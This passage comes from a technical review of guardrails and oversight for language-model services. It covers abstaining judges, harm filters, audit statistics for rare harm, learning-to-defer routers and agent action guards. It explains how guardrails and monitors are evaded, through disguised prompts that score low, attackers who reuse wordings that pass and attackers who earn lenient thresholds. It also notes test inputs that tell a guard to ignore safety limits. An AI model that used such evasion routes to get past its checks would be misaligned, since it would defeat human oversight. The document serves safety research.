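Badshah and colleagues built a system in which one language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is right. If the judge's uncertainty is low enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review, which the experiments left out. Four judge models assessed the answers of two models on four sets of questions, for 32 combinations. Each of 100 random splits used half of the questions to set the two uncertainty thresholds and the other half to test them.

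The average error among the verdicts kept was at or below the cap in every combination, but the systems achieved this by leaving cases undecided. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With errors capped at 20%, it decided 74% of the cases. With a 5% cap it decided none, and no combination on any of the four sets decided more than 21%.

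Most of the gain came from new evidence. Without web search, the same judge decided 5% of the HotpotQA cases at the 20% cap. Asking it to check its own verdict raised that to 7%, and letting it search the web raised it to 74%.

The guarantee behind these figures is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds are the best of many pairs that Badshah and colleagues tried on the same data. Correcting for this search cut coverage at the 20% cap from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another set. They argue that the correction is much too strict, since neighboring thresholds keep almost the same cases, and their measured error rates support them. That defence works for a 20% cap, which a thousand test questions can check, but it would not work for a cap of one in a million. The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as an error. In the main experiments, another language model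 compared each answer with a reference answer, which judgments of harm don't have. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact match in wording instead, coverage for one judge fell from 56% to zero at a 15% cap.

Systems built for safety tend to come without guarantees. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) combines five detectors, covering unsafe content, model uncertainty, knowledge limits, context and repetition. The checks that need less computation run first, and only unresolved requests go on to the others. The thresholds are stricter for medicine and finance than for creative writing, and more lenient for users with a good history. On a set of prompts labelled by domain, adjusting the thresholds raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 80% to 98% and cut false alarms from 15 to 3.

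In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt in a test of 600, but half the prompts it stopped were harmless. Even if all 600 had been unsafe, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.5%. The user histories were simulated, so the tests do not show what happens when an attacker behaves well for a month to earn a more lenient threshold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests phrased in innocent language can still get through.

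*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests an arrangement closer to deferral. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any judgment a developer specifies, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. The simple filter blocks every prompt that scores 0.5 or more. The tiered version passes prompts below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For scores in between, a small language model writes an answer, and Jev checks the answer without seeing the prompt. The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts, many of which only sound dangerous.

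| | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Simple filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered filter refused fewer safe prompts and answered more harmful ones, as any more lenient filter would. Raising the simple filter's cut-off to 0.765 also brought refusals of safe prompts down to 4.0%, with only 4.6% of harmful prompts answered. Tuning all three of the tiered filter's thresholds improved its figure to 3.9%, but the advantage disappeared on prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had not used for tuning.

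The second check added little because it barely separated harmful prompts from safe ones. It blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of the 43 answers to safe prompts (14%), a gap of 5 points, compared with 75 for the reviewer in the example. The gap may be small partly because some harmful prompts got harmless answers, which the check correctly released. Human experts might do better, but this experiment did not include any.

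### Why rarity defeats certification

The methods above cap errors at 1% to 25%. The service in the example passes 998,991 requests a day, of which one is harmful, and an operator might want to certify that the rate of harmful requests among those passed is below one in a million. If the true rate is r, the chance that n random audits find nothing harmful is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿʳ. That chance drops to 5% when nr is about 3, so after n clean audits the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Salem and colleagues use the same reasoning to point out that their own result, no violations in 500 trials, still allows a true rate as high as about 0.6%.

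Showing that fewer than one in a million passed requests are harmful takes about 3 million clean audits. At 15 minutes each, that is 750,000 hours, or roughly 375 people working for a year. Conformal risk control would need about a third as many audits, because it guarantees the rate only on average.

Even a service that just met the standard would probably fail the audit. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, an audit of 3 million requests has only a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. If the audit finds one, the service would need to audit about 4.7 million requests in total. To have a 74% chance of finding none in the first 3 million, the service would need a true rate of one in ten million, ten times lower than the rate it is trying to prove.

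The calculation also assumes that auditors make no mistakes. If the reviewer from the example did the audits, missing 20% of harmful requests would raise the number of audits needed to 3.75 million. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because a reviewer who wrongly objects to 5% of harmless requests would report about 150,000 of them as harmful in 3 million audits, when the expected number of harmful requests is 3. Someone would have to recheck every report with almost no errors.

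### What stratified sampling can save

Auditors can use stratified sampling, in which they divide passed requests into groups, for instance by harm score, and sample more heavily from the groups they worry about. If they find no harmful requests in any group, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is 3 times the largest ratio of a group's share of traffic to its number of audits. This bound is lowest when they audit each group in proportion to its traffic. It is then 3/n, the same as with uniform sampling, so stratification alone does not reduce the 3 million.

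An operator needs fewer audits if it is willing to assume something about where the harm lies. Suppose the 1% of passed requests with the highest harm scores form one group, and the operator assumes that each of the other requests is at least 100 times less likely to be harmful. Then the overall rate is at most about 0.02 times the rate in the top group, and about 60,000 clean audits of that group are enough. They would take 15,000 hours instead of 750,000. But this reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the scorer ranks requests correctly, and a harmful request that gets a very low score violates it. An operator could test the assumption only by auditing the low-scoring requests, which would take the original number of audits.

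Stratified sampling is better for finding mistakes than for proving there are none. In the example, auditing 1,000 random passed requests a day would roughly double the reviewers' workload and include the day's one harmful request about once in 1,000 days. If that request usually ranks among the 10,000 highest-scoring passed requests, auditing 1,000 of those at random would include it about once in ten days. Each harmful request found could help correct the scorer, but the audits could not certify the scorer.

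### Errors that nobody reviews

Reviewers label only the requests that the system flags, a limitation statisticians call the selective-labels problem. In the example, reviewers examine 1,009 requests a day and find 7.2 harmful ones on average, but their records don't include the harmful request that the scorer passed. If the operator measured the scorer against the harmful requests that reviewers found, the scorer would appear to catch 100% of them, because reviewers see only what it flags. Calibrating a cap on the miss rate with those requests would fail for the same reason.

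The records can look better as the system gets worse. If attackers found a new phrasing and the scorer caught 5 harmful requests a day instead of 9, the reviewers would identify 4 instead of 7.2. An operator who watched only that number might conclude that attacks were becoming rarer. Retraining the scorer on the reviewers' verdicts would not correct this, since the new phrasing would be missing from the training data. Harms sometimes come to light in other ways, such as through a police investigation, but relying on this is a poor plan when the harm could be a pandemic.

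Random audits of passed requests are the direct remedy. Each request needs a known, nonzero chance of selection so that auditors can weight the results to represent all traffic, and reviewers should not know whether a request was flagged or passed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies this to systems whose inputs change over time. It labels a random sample of cases from a time window and computes an upper bound on the selective risk in that window. The bound stays valid however often the operator checks it, so the operator can stop as soon as it crosses a limit. Audits find frequent failures quickly and rare ones slowly. If a change to the scorer let 1 harmful request in 100 through, 300 audits would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate rose from one in a million to ten in a million, 1,000 audits a day would take about 100 days on average to include the first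 harmful request.

### Confident mistakes

Abstention removes only the errors that the system makes with low confidence, and the most dangerous errors may not be among them. A harmful request that is novel or disguised can get a harm score close to 0. A confidence threshold would send such a request to a reviewer only if it sent nearly every request.

Language models make confident mistakes even on questions much easier than judging harm. Badshah and colleagues show a judge accepting the claim that Chad's flag is plain green, with an explanation that expresses no doubt. A web search corrected the verdict. But the system normally searches only when its measured uncertainty is high, so the mistake would have stood if measured uncertainty had been low.

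Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results show how far a certificate can mislead when the harmful examples are too obvious. One of their two collections of harmful prompts consists of blunt requests. Jev gave these an average score of 0.98, and the simple filter let 2 of 520 through. That collection alone gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the share that get past the filter. The prompts in the other collection are less blunt, though nobody designed them to defeat Jev. Their average score was 0.87, and the same filter let through 15 of 200, or 7.5%.

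An attacker can try many wordings and reuse one that reliably passes, so a miss rate measured on past traffic does not limit the attacker's success. Random audits ignore the harm score, so a well-disguised request is as likely to be audited as any other. The auditor still has to see through the disguise, probably from the text of a single request. Reading the account's other requests makes that easier, but it takes more time per audit and helps only if the attacker's earlier attempts came from the same account.

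## Learning to defer: training the rule that decides who judges

A confidence threshold sends a case to a reviewer when the software's confidence is low, whether or not the reviewer knows the subject. The cost rule accounts for the reviewer's mistakes but uses the same error rates for every request. Learning to defer, a problem that Madras and colleagues set out in 2018, lets those rates vary between requests. It trains a router, the part of the system that decides who judges each case, on the reviewer's past verdicts so that the router can estimate where the reviewer is likely to be right.

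### When the reviewer is worse than the software

Suppose 200 requests need a verdict, 100 about virology and 100 about industrial chemistry, and the only reviewer is a virologist. For now, allowing a harmful request and blocking a harmless one count as equally bad errors.

| | Software right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (100 requests) | 90 | 97 |
| Chemistry (100 requests) | 60 | 52 |

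The software alone makes 50 errors. If the service sends the reviewer the half of the requests on which the software's confidence is lowest, the reviewer gets the chemistry requests. The total then rises to 58, because the reviewer is a virologist and does little better than chance on chemistry. Sending the virology requests instead cuts the total to 43, although the software's confidence on those was already fairly high.

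Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a system loss, the error rate of the software and the reviewer together:

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

Here x is the request, y is the truth, h(x) is the software's verdict and m is the reviewer's. The router's decision r(x) is 1 if it defers and 0 if it does not. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. Only the error of whoever judged a case is counted.

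Mozannar and Sontag prove that a simple comparison gives the lowest possible system loss. The software picks its most likely answer, and the router defers whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The rule defers when the reviewer is at least as likely as the software to be correct on such a request. In the example, it defers when the reviewer's chance is 97% and the software's is 90%, but not when they are 52% and 60%. If every deferral instead carries a fixed penalty, the comparison becomes Chow's rule.

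The rule accounts for a reviewer who has knowledge the software lacks, but the router has to predict from the request alone whether that knowledge will help.

### "Defer" as an extra answer

The system loss is hard to minimize directly because it counts errors. A small change to a network's settings usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more answer the model can give.

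1. The network gives a raw score to each of three answers: "harmless", "harmful" and "defer".
2. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. For each training case, the loss is −log of the share given to the true answer. If the reviewer judged that case correctly, the loss also includes −log of the share given to "defer".
4. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.
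5. In use, the answer with the largest share wins. If that is "defer", the request goes to the reviewer.

Every training case pushes the network toward the true answer, and cases that the reviewer got right also push it toward "defer". The balance of these pushes determines who should judge. Let q be the reviewer's chance of being correct on a certain kind of request. Mozannar and Sontag show that the average loss is lowest when the network gives each ordinary answer a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + q, and gives "defer" a share of q divided by 1 + q. All the shares have the same divisor, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the best rule would defer.

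Suppose a chemistry request is harmless with probability 0.6. With the virologist, who is right 52% of the time, the shares are 0.39 for "harmless", 0.26 for "harmful" and 0.34 for "defer", so the software decides. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the shares would be 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41, and the request would go to the reviewer.

A simpler method is to train the software alone, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag built a toy case in which this fails. The data contain two groups, the reviewer is always right on the larger one, and the software can only draw a straight line between the classes. Trained alone, it draws a line that fits neither group well. Trained together with the router, it can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag also add a weight,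 α, that makes cases the reviewer gets right count less in the software's training.

This specialization makes a guardrail weakest on the subjects its reviewer covers, and the guardrail may have to decide those cases itself when the reviewer is off duty or has a full queue. A team that expects such gaps has reason to train the guardrail on all subjects, even if the guardrail and reviewer together then perform slightly worse when the reviewer is available.

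### Consistency and realizable consistency

A surrogate loss is useful only if minimizing it reduces the errors that matter. Researchers call it consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimizing it leads to the best possible rule when the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any rule. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first with this guarantee for learning to defer with more than two classes.

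A second guarantee, realizable consistency, accounts for the limits of real models. A loss is realizable-consistent if minimizing it over a restricted family of models finds a pair of software and router that makes no errors together with the reviewer, whenever the family contains such a pair. For example, if the software and the router can each only draw a straight line, and some pair of lines would make no errors together with the reviewer, minimizing the loss must find such a pair. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the 2020 loss and the other methods available at the time can fail to find an error-free pair even when one exists.

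The formula suggests why. Suppose the reviewer is right on a case and the router defers with a share of 0.99, leaving 0.005 for the true answer. The decision is correct, but the 2020 loss charges about 5.3 for it, nearly all because the true answer has a small share. The loss on such a case can never fall below about 1.4, which it reaches when the true answer and "defer" each get half. Training thus spends a limited model's capacity on cases that it has already handed over. The 2023 loss adds the two shares before taking the logarithm:

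−2 log(share of the true answer + share of "defer")

when the reviewer is right, and −2 log(share of the true answer) when the reviewer is wrong. The confident deferral now costs about 0.01.

The guarantee holds at the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair of straight-line rules with an error rate even slightly below 50%, even when an error-free pair exists. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary data may be far easier. For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method that turns the search into an integer program with two yes-or-no variables for each training case.

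They could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the older sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and derived a wider family of losses with both guarantees. Let c be the cost of deferring a case, between 0 and 1. They rewrite the deferral loss as c whenever the output is not the true answer, including when it is "defer", plus 1 − c whenever the output is neither the true answer nor "defer". A wrong verdict then costs c + (1 − c) = 1 and a deferral costs c. Replacing the two conditions with smooth functions gives the new losses, and some choices of function work for any deferral cost.

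The 2020 method can give impossible estimates of the reviewer's chance of being right. It divides the softmax share for "defer" by one minus that share, so a share of 0.6 gives an estimate of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss of 2022 gives each answer a separate yes-or-no prediction, so the "defer" output estimates the reviewer's chance of being right directly and stays between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues later got valid probabilities from a modified softmax. A guardrail that weighs misses against wrong blocks needs these estimates, because the largest share alone doesn't show how much deferring would help.

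The other repair addresses underfitting. If the reviewer is always right, the 2020 loss is lowest when the software gives the true answer a probability of only one half, even when that answer is certain, so the software trains toward a less definite target. In 2022, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a post-hoc correction that learns only the deferral rule, after the software has been trained. This suits an operator that buys its guardrail from another company and cannot retrain it.

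### Rare harm and unequal costs

Most of these methods count every error as equal, which works badly when harm is rare. Only 9 of the service's 1,009 flagged requests are harmful, so allowing all 1,009 produces 9 errors. The reviewer, who catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, would make about 52 errors, mostly wrong blocks. A router trained perfectly on the system loss would therefore never defer and would allow every request, including all 9 harmful ones.

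Mao, Mohri and Zhong's general costs do not solve this, because they vary the cost of a deferral but still charge 1 for every software error, whether a miss or a wrong block. Mozannar and Sontag's paper contains a broader loss that does. It assigns a cost to each possible answer on each training case and weights −log of each share by the highest cost on that case minus the cost of that answer. With the costs used so far for a serious harm (1,000 for a miss, 10 for a wrong block and 1 for a review), the weights are:

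| Training case | Allow | Block | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, reviewer catches it | 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Harmful, reviewer misses it | 1 | 1,001 | 0 |
| Harmless, reviewer clears it | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Harmless, reviewer blocks it | 11 | 1 | 0 |

For the flagged requests, these weights give shares of about 29% for "allow", 26% for "block" and 45% for "defer", so the router sends these requests to the reviewer, as the cost rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is also consistent.

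Consistency assumes unlimited data, however, and harmful examples are scarce. Suppose the service trained on a full day's traffic with a reviewer's verdict on every request, which would take 250,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The 10 harmful requests would carry about 0.1% of the total weight. A network could ignore them and still have a nearly perfect average loss, and a small improvement on the harmless requests could outweigh a large mistake on the harmful ones. If the harm is a catastrophe, the 10 requests carry about half the total weight, and each counts as much as about 97,000 harmless ones. Training then depends heavily on those 10 requests, and one wrong label among them can change how the router handles similar requests.

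A common remedy is to oversample, adding harmful examples until they make up perhaps half of the training set. This multiplies the odds of harm by about 100,000. A flagged request with a 0.9% chance of being harmful would then look 99.9% likely to be harmful, and the router would learn the best rule for traffic in which half of all requests are attacks. An operator can correct this by dividing the odds by the same factor, but only if the router's outputs are accurate probabilities. Oversampling also adds no information if it repeats the same few attacks.

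Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, criticize oversampling and extra penalties for rare classes because these methods change the distribution being learned and give inconsistent results in practice. They study a related imbalance, in which one expert is the best choice for most inputs and the router learns to send nearly everything to that expert, overlooking specialists. Their method gives each expert its own margin, the lead that expert's score must have over the others before training treats a case as settled. They report improvements on four image datasets and on routing questions among language models, where an older method overused an expensive general model.

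The guardrail has this imbalance too, since the software is the better judge of more than 99% of requests and the reviewer is the specialist. Separate margins might keep a router from underusing the reviewer. But the experts in the study were fixed, pre-trained models that researchers can easily run on every training example. Harmful requests are rare in the guardrail's data, and margins provide no information about how often a reviewer catches attacks that hardly ever appear.

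### Verdicts and a ground truth

To train a router, an operator needs both a reviewer's verdict and the correct answer for each training case. Mozannar and colleagues stress that this makes the data expensive. In their chest X-ray example, the correct answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the verdict would come from a radiologist outside that group.

Harm judgments have no such reliable truth. If an operator blocks a request, nobody finds out whether it would have led to an attack. A panel of experts can supply a label, but the router then learns where the reviewer agrees with the panel. If the panel and the reviewer miss the same disguised request, the reviewer's mistake will count as a correct verdict. Using the reviewer's own verdicts as the truth would be worse. The reviewer would then always be right by definition, and the router would defer every case unless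 training penalized deferral.

Training the router also requires enough harmful cases in each subject to show where the reviewer is weak. With 100 harmful cases, an operator can estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Ten subjects would require 1,000 cases, or 111 days of the example's flagged harmful requests, even if they are spread evenly across subjects and someone identifies every one. Testers can write attacks to fill the gap, but the router then learns how well the reviewer catches attacks written in the testers' style.

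Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce the number of verdicts needed for training. Their system converts a small set of a reviewer's past decisions, each paired with the correct answer, into a list of numbers that represents the reviewer. A second network uses this list to predict whether the reviewer would be right on a new case. The predictions serve as artificial verdicts for the rest of the training data, and the same list later lets the router adjust to a reviewer it was not trained on. In the test with the fewest verdicts, each reviewer supplied 20, two for each of the ten categories in a set of pictures. Ramgolam and colleagues report that performance rapidly approached that of a system trained on complete verdicts.

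The ten reviewers were simulated. Each was always right on 8 of the 10 categories and always wrong on the other two, so a couple of examples per category were enough to reveal the pattern. A person who catches 80% of harmful requests and misses the cleverest 20% is much harder to characterize from a few examples. The method also requires the true answer for every training case, so it saves reviewers' time but doesn't provide the true answers that harm judgments lack.

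### Several reviewers

Knowing where a reviewer is weak is most useful when someone else can take the case. Suppose the reviewer in the example specializes in the subjects that make up 80% of the flagged requests. In those subjects, the reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. On the other 20% of flagged requests, the reviewer catches 20% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 17% of harmless ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Overall, the reviewer still catches 80% and wrongly blocks 5%, and every flagged request still has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. The table gives the daily cost for a serious harm.

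| Flagged requests | Allow all | Block all | Ask the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reviewer's specialty | 7,200 | 8,000 | 1,327 |
| Outside it | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,982 |

A router that uses only the averages sends everything to the reviewer, and the service loses 3,309 units a day. A router that has learned the reviewer's strengths keeps the requests outside the reviewer's specialty and allows them, reducing the loss to 3,127. The gain is small because the software cannot judge those requests well either. Allowing them loses less than blocking them only while the loss from a miss is below about 1,100 units. Adding a second reviewer who is as good on these requests as the first is on the rest would cut the loss on them to 332 and the total to 1,659. If the harm is catastrophic, neither specialist comes near the 99.9% catch rate that review would need.

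The training extends easily to several reviewers. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give each expert a separate "defer" answer, and each training case adds one term per expert. A term counts for more when its expert was right and is cheaper to consult. The rule can then choose between an experienced virologist and a cheaper generalist for the same request. Dang and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong that brings realizable consistency to routing among several experts, and a method by Montreuil and colleagues that consults the best few experts instead of one.

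Each added reviewer worsens the shortage of data, because the router has to learn every reviewer's catch rate in every subject. With 9 flagged harmful requests a day and 10 reviewers, each reviewer would see fewer than one a day on average unless several judged the same request.

### Reviewers whose skill changes

The methods above treat a reviewer's skill as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If the reviewer's catch rate in the example fell by the same 11 points during a shift, from 80% to 69%, the upper edge of the defer band for a serious harm would fall from 0.041 to 0.027. A request with a harm score of 0.03 should then go to the reviewer at the start of the shift and be blocked at the end.

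Mou and colleagues keep the comparison between reviewer and software, but let the reviewer's chance of being right depend on time. One version of their router has a separate "defer" output for each position in the reviewer's sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case and also takes as input whether the reviewer's last checked verdict was correct. The system can check the reviewer only on cases it deferred, so this input stays the same whenever the software decides.

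Mou and colleagues trained the routers to sort small pictures into ten categories, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy varied over time as that of three real annotators had. A standard router that ignores time got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the pictures right with the three reviewers, and the recurrent router got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were about the same, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per person the smallest could be chance. On 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech, with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points. A test on chest X-rays also showed gains, but they had amplified the drift there to make the methods easier to tell apart, so we can infer little from the size of those gains about a real hospital.

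Most of the benefit came from knowing the reviewer's usual daily pattern. Removing all feedback about the reviewer's correctness reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. That is encouraging for a guardrail, where nobody can tell a reviewer within minutes whether a verdict was right. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, and without it a harm reviewer's bad day would be just as hard to notice. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depended only on the time, not on the difficulty of the case, so the experiments do not show whether a tired reviewer misses subtle attacks first.

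Dang and colleagues study reviewers whose availability and skill change over time. For each case, their system sees who is available, chooses to answer or to ask one of them, and learns only whether that choice was right. Because it never learns what the others would have said, it sometimes chooses at random to learn about them. Dang and colleagues prove that the system's regret, its total excess loss over the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than the number of cases to the power two-thirds, so the average excess per case shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that a simple linear scoring model fits the problem well. In their main test, three simulated experts sorted news articles into four topics while their areas of knowledge shifted, and the system kept sending articles to experts who were usually right about them.

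Random choices are acceptable when mistakes do little harm. In the schedule that Dang and colleagues use for their proof, the system acts at random on case number t with probability t^(−1/3). Over the example's first million requests, that makes about 15,000 random decisions, split evenly among allowing, blocking and asking. The service would send about 5,000 requests for review at random, five times the usual daily load, and would wrongly block another 5,000 harmless requests. It would also allow an average of about 0.05 harmful requests a day at random. If the harm were catastrophic, the expected loss would be 50,000 units, five times the loss from blocking every flagged request. A service could instead randomize only which reviewer it asks, which wouldn't release any request without a verdict, but it would then learn nothing about the requests it never sends to anyone.

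The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed before the system makes its random choices. An attacker who watches which requests get through and rewrites the next one accordingly violates that assumption. Another obstacle is that a service gets no feedback when it wrongly allows a harmful request.

### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard for AI agents that act in office software. Before each action, the guard reads the user's task, the agent's previous steps, the proposed action and sometimes a note about the user's preferences. It then decides whether the agent should carry out the action, ask the user or refuse. Because the agent asks the user rather than an outside expert, the arrangement resembles ChatGPT agent's confirmations more than a review by a biologist.

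The data came from agents working in nine real programs that Chen and colleagues ran on their own machines, including a code repository, a password manager and a medical records system, all filled with invented content. They added tasks from five public collections. Two language models labelled each step using a list of 14 patterns. Under these patterns, an agent should execute actions such as reading data, ask a question when an action is harmless in itself but its target or purpose is unclear, and refuse some actions whatever the user wants. The researchers settled disagreements between the two models and checked the whole test set. This produced 9,203 labelled steps, with 7,767 used for training and 1,436 for testing.

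They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to produce one of the three decisions. If refusal is the most likely, the guard refuses. Otherwise, it compares the other two by computing

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and carries out the action if q is at least a threshold τ. Raising τ makes the guard ask more often, and lowering it makes the guard ask less, without any retraining. The best balance on the test set was at 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support program, which fits the greater damage that a wrong step with passwords can do.

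| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Actions to refuse that it refused | 92.7% | 82.1% | 52.0% |
| Needless questions (share of actions to execute) | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Missing questions (share of actions to ask about) | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |

Safety Sentry was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, while the larger models had only a prompt, so part of its lead is probably familiarity with those rules. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold behind these figures, 0.68, on the test set itself, but they report similar results with 0.65, which they chose on separate data. On an email program kept out of training, Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller, with scores of 85.4% and 80.8%, and its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%.

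The guard also learned to adapt to the user. Chen and colleagues paired identical actions with and without a note about the user, choosing notes that changed the right decision. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every deletion, while another might have approved a routine task in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, and Safety Sentry's from 88.4% to 87.0%. When they retrained the guard without the examples that included notes, its accuracy on cases with notes dropped by 13 points. Some notes simulated an attack and contained instructions to ignore a safety limit, which the guard was supposed to refuse despite the note.

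Safety Sentry learns when to ask the user a question, but not whether the user will answer it well. Its "ask" label comes from the list of patterns, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's method rewards a deferral only if the reviewer was right. Ignoring the quality of the answer is reasonable when the doubt is about what the user wants, because the user knows that best. It fails if the user approves without reading or is the attacker, and safety then depends entirely on the guard's refusals.

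Those refusals, like any other guardrail's, would mostly be false alarms if few actions deserved refusal. About 28% of the test actions called for refusal, and judging by the published scores, the guard also refused about 4% of the rest. If only one action in 100,000 deserved refusal, as in the example, roughly one refusal in 4,000 would be correct. Chen and colleagues tested only office tasks, where such actions may be more common, and they describe the guard as one layer among several. An operator could send refused actions to an expert instead of stopping them, but at that rate the expert would have to reject thousands of false alarms for each action that deserved refusal.

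## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

Training a router to minimize average loss makes sense if the service can recover from each mistake. If one mistake can cause a pandemic, later good decisions do not make up for it. The designer then has to limit the chance of ever making such a mistake, which depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate.

### How small risks compound

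If each decision carries an independent risk p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in T decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% over a million decisions.

| Risk per decision | 100,000 decisions | 1 million decisions | 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The service in the example passes about a million requests a day, of which one is harmful. If one a day is the average and harmful requests arrive independently, at least one gets through on 63% of days. To keep the chance of passing any in a year below 1%, the service would need an error rate below about 1 in 36 billion.

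When risks are small, the chance of a disaster is close to their sum, so the designer has to control the total, as Bengio and colleagues do by capping accumulated risk. Most learning theory instead controls the average, counting a learner as successful if its average shortfall per step shrinks to zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first hundred million passes that test because its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, even if any of those mistakes was fatal.

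### Why the learner needs someone to ask

Learning by trial and error fails when a trial can be fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which, so no method can do better than guess. Patient exploration does not remove the problem. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

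One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to let the learner consult a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, before it acts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave an early guarantee for this approach, but it assumes the learner knows that its environment is on a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states. Later work removes the need for a finite list, which matters for a guardrail because it rarely sees the same request twice.

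### Asking about unfamiliar cases

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that tries to maximize its chance of getting through a whole run without catastrophe. At each step the learner sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through the run. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own. The goal is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks to approach zero as the run gets longer.

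Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a learner generally cannot stay safe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero. In some situations, the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the range of possible cases into sections and decide separately for each section which of two actions is safe, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the learner in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 if their smoothness constant is 1, but the learner guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

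The learner can succeed if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

1. It keeps a set of candidate rules for the mentor's behavior and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. It draws a rule according to the weights and checks what action that rule proposes.
3. It looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor.
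4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time to update the weights.

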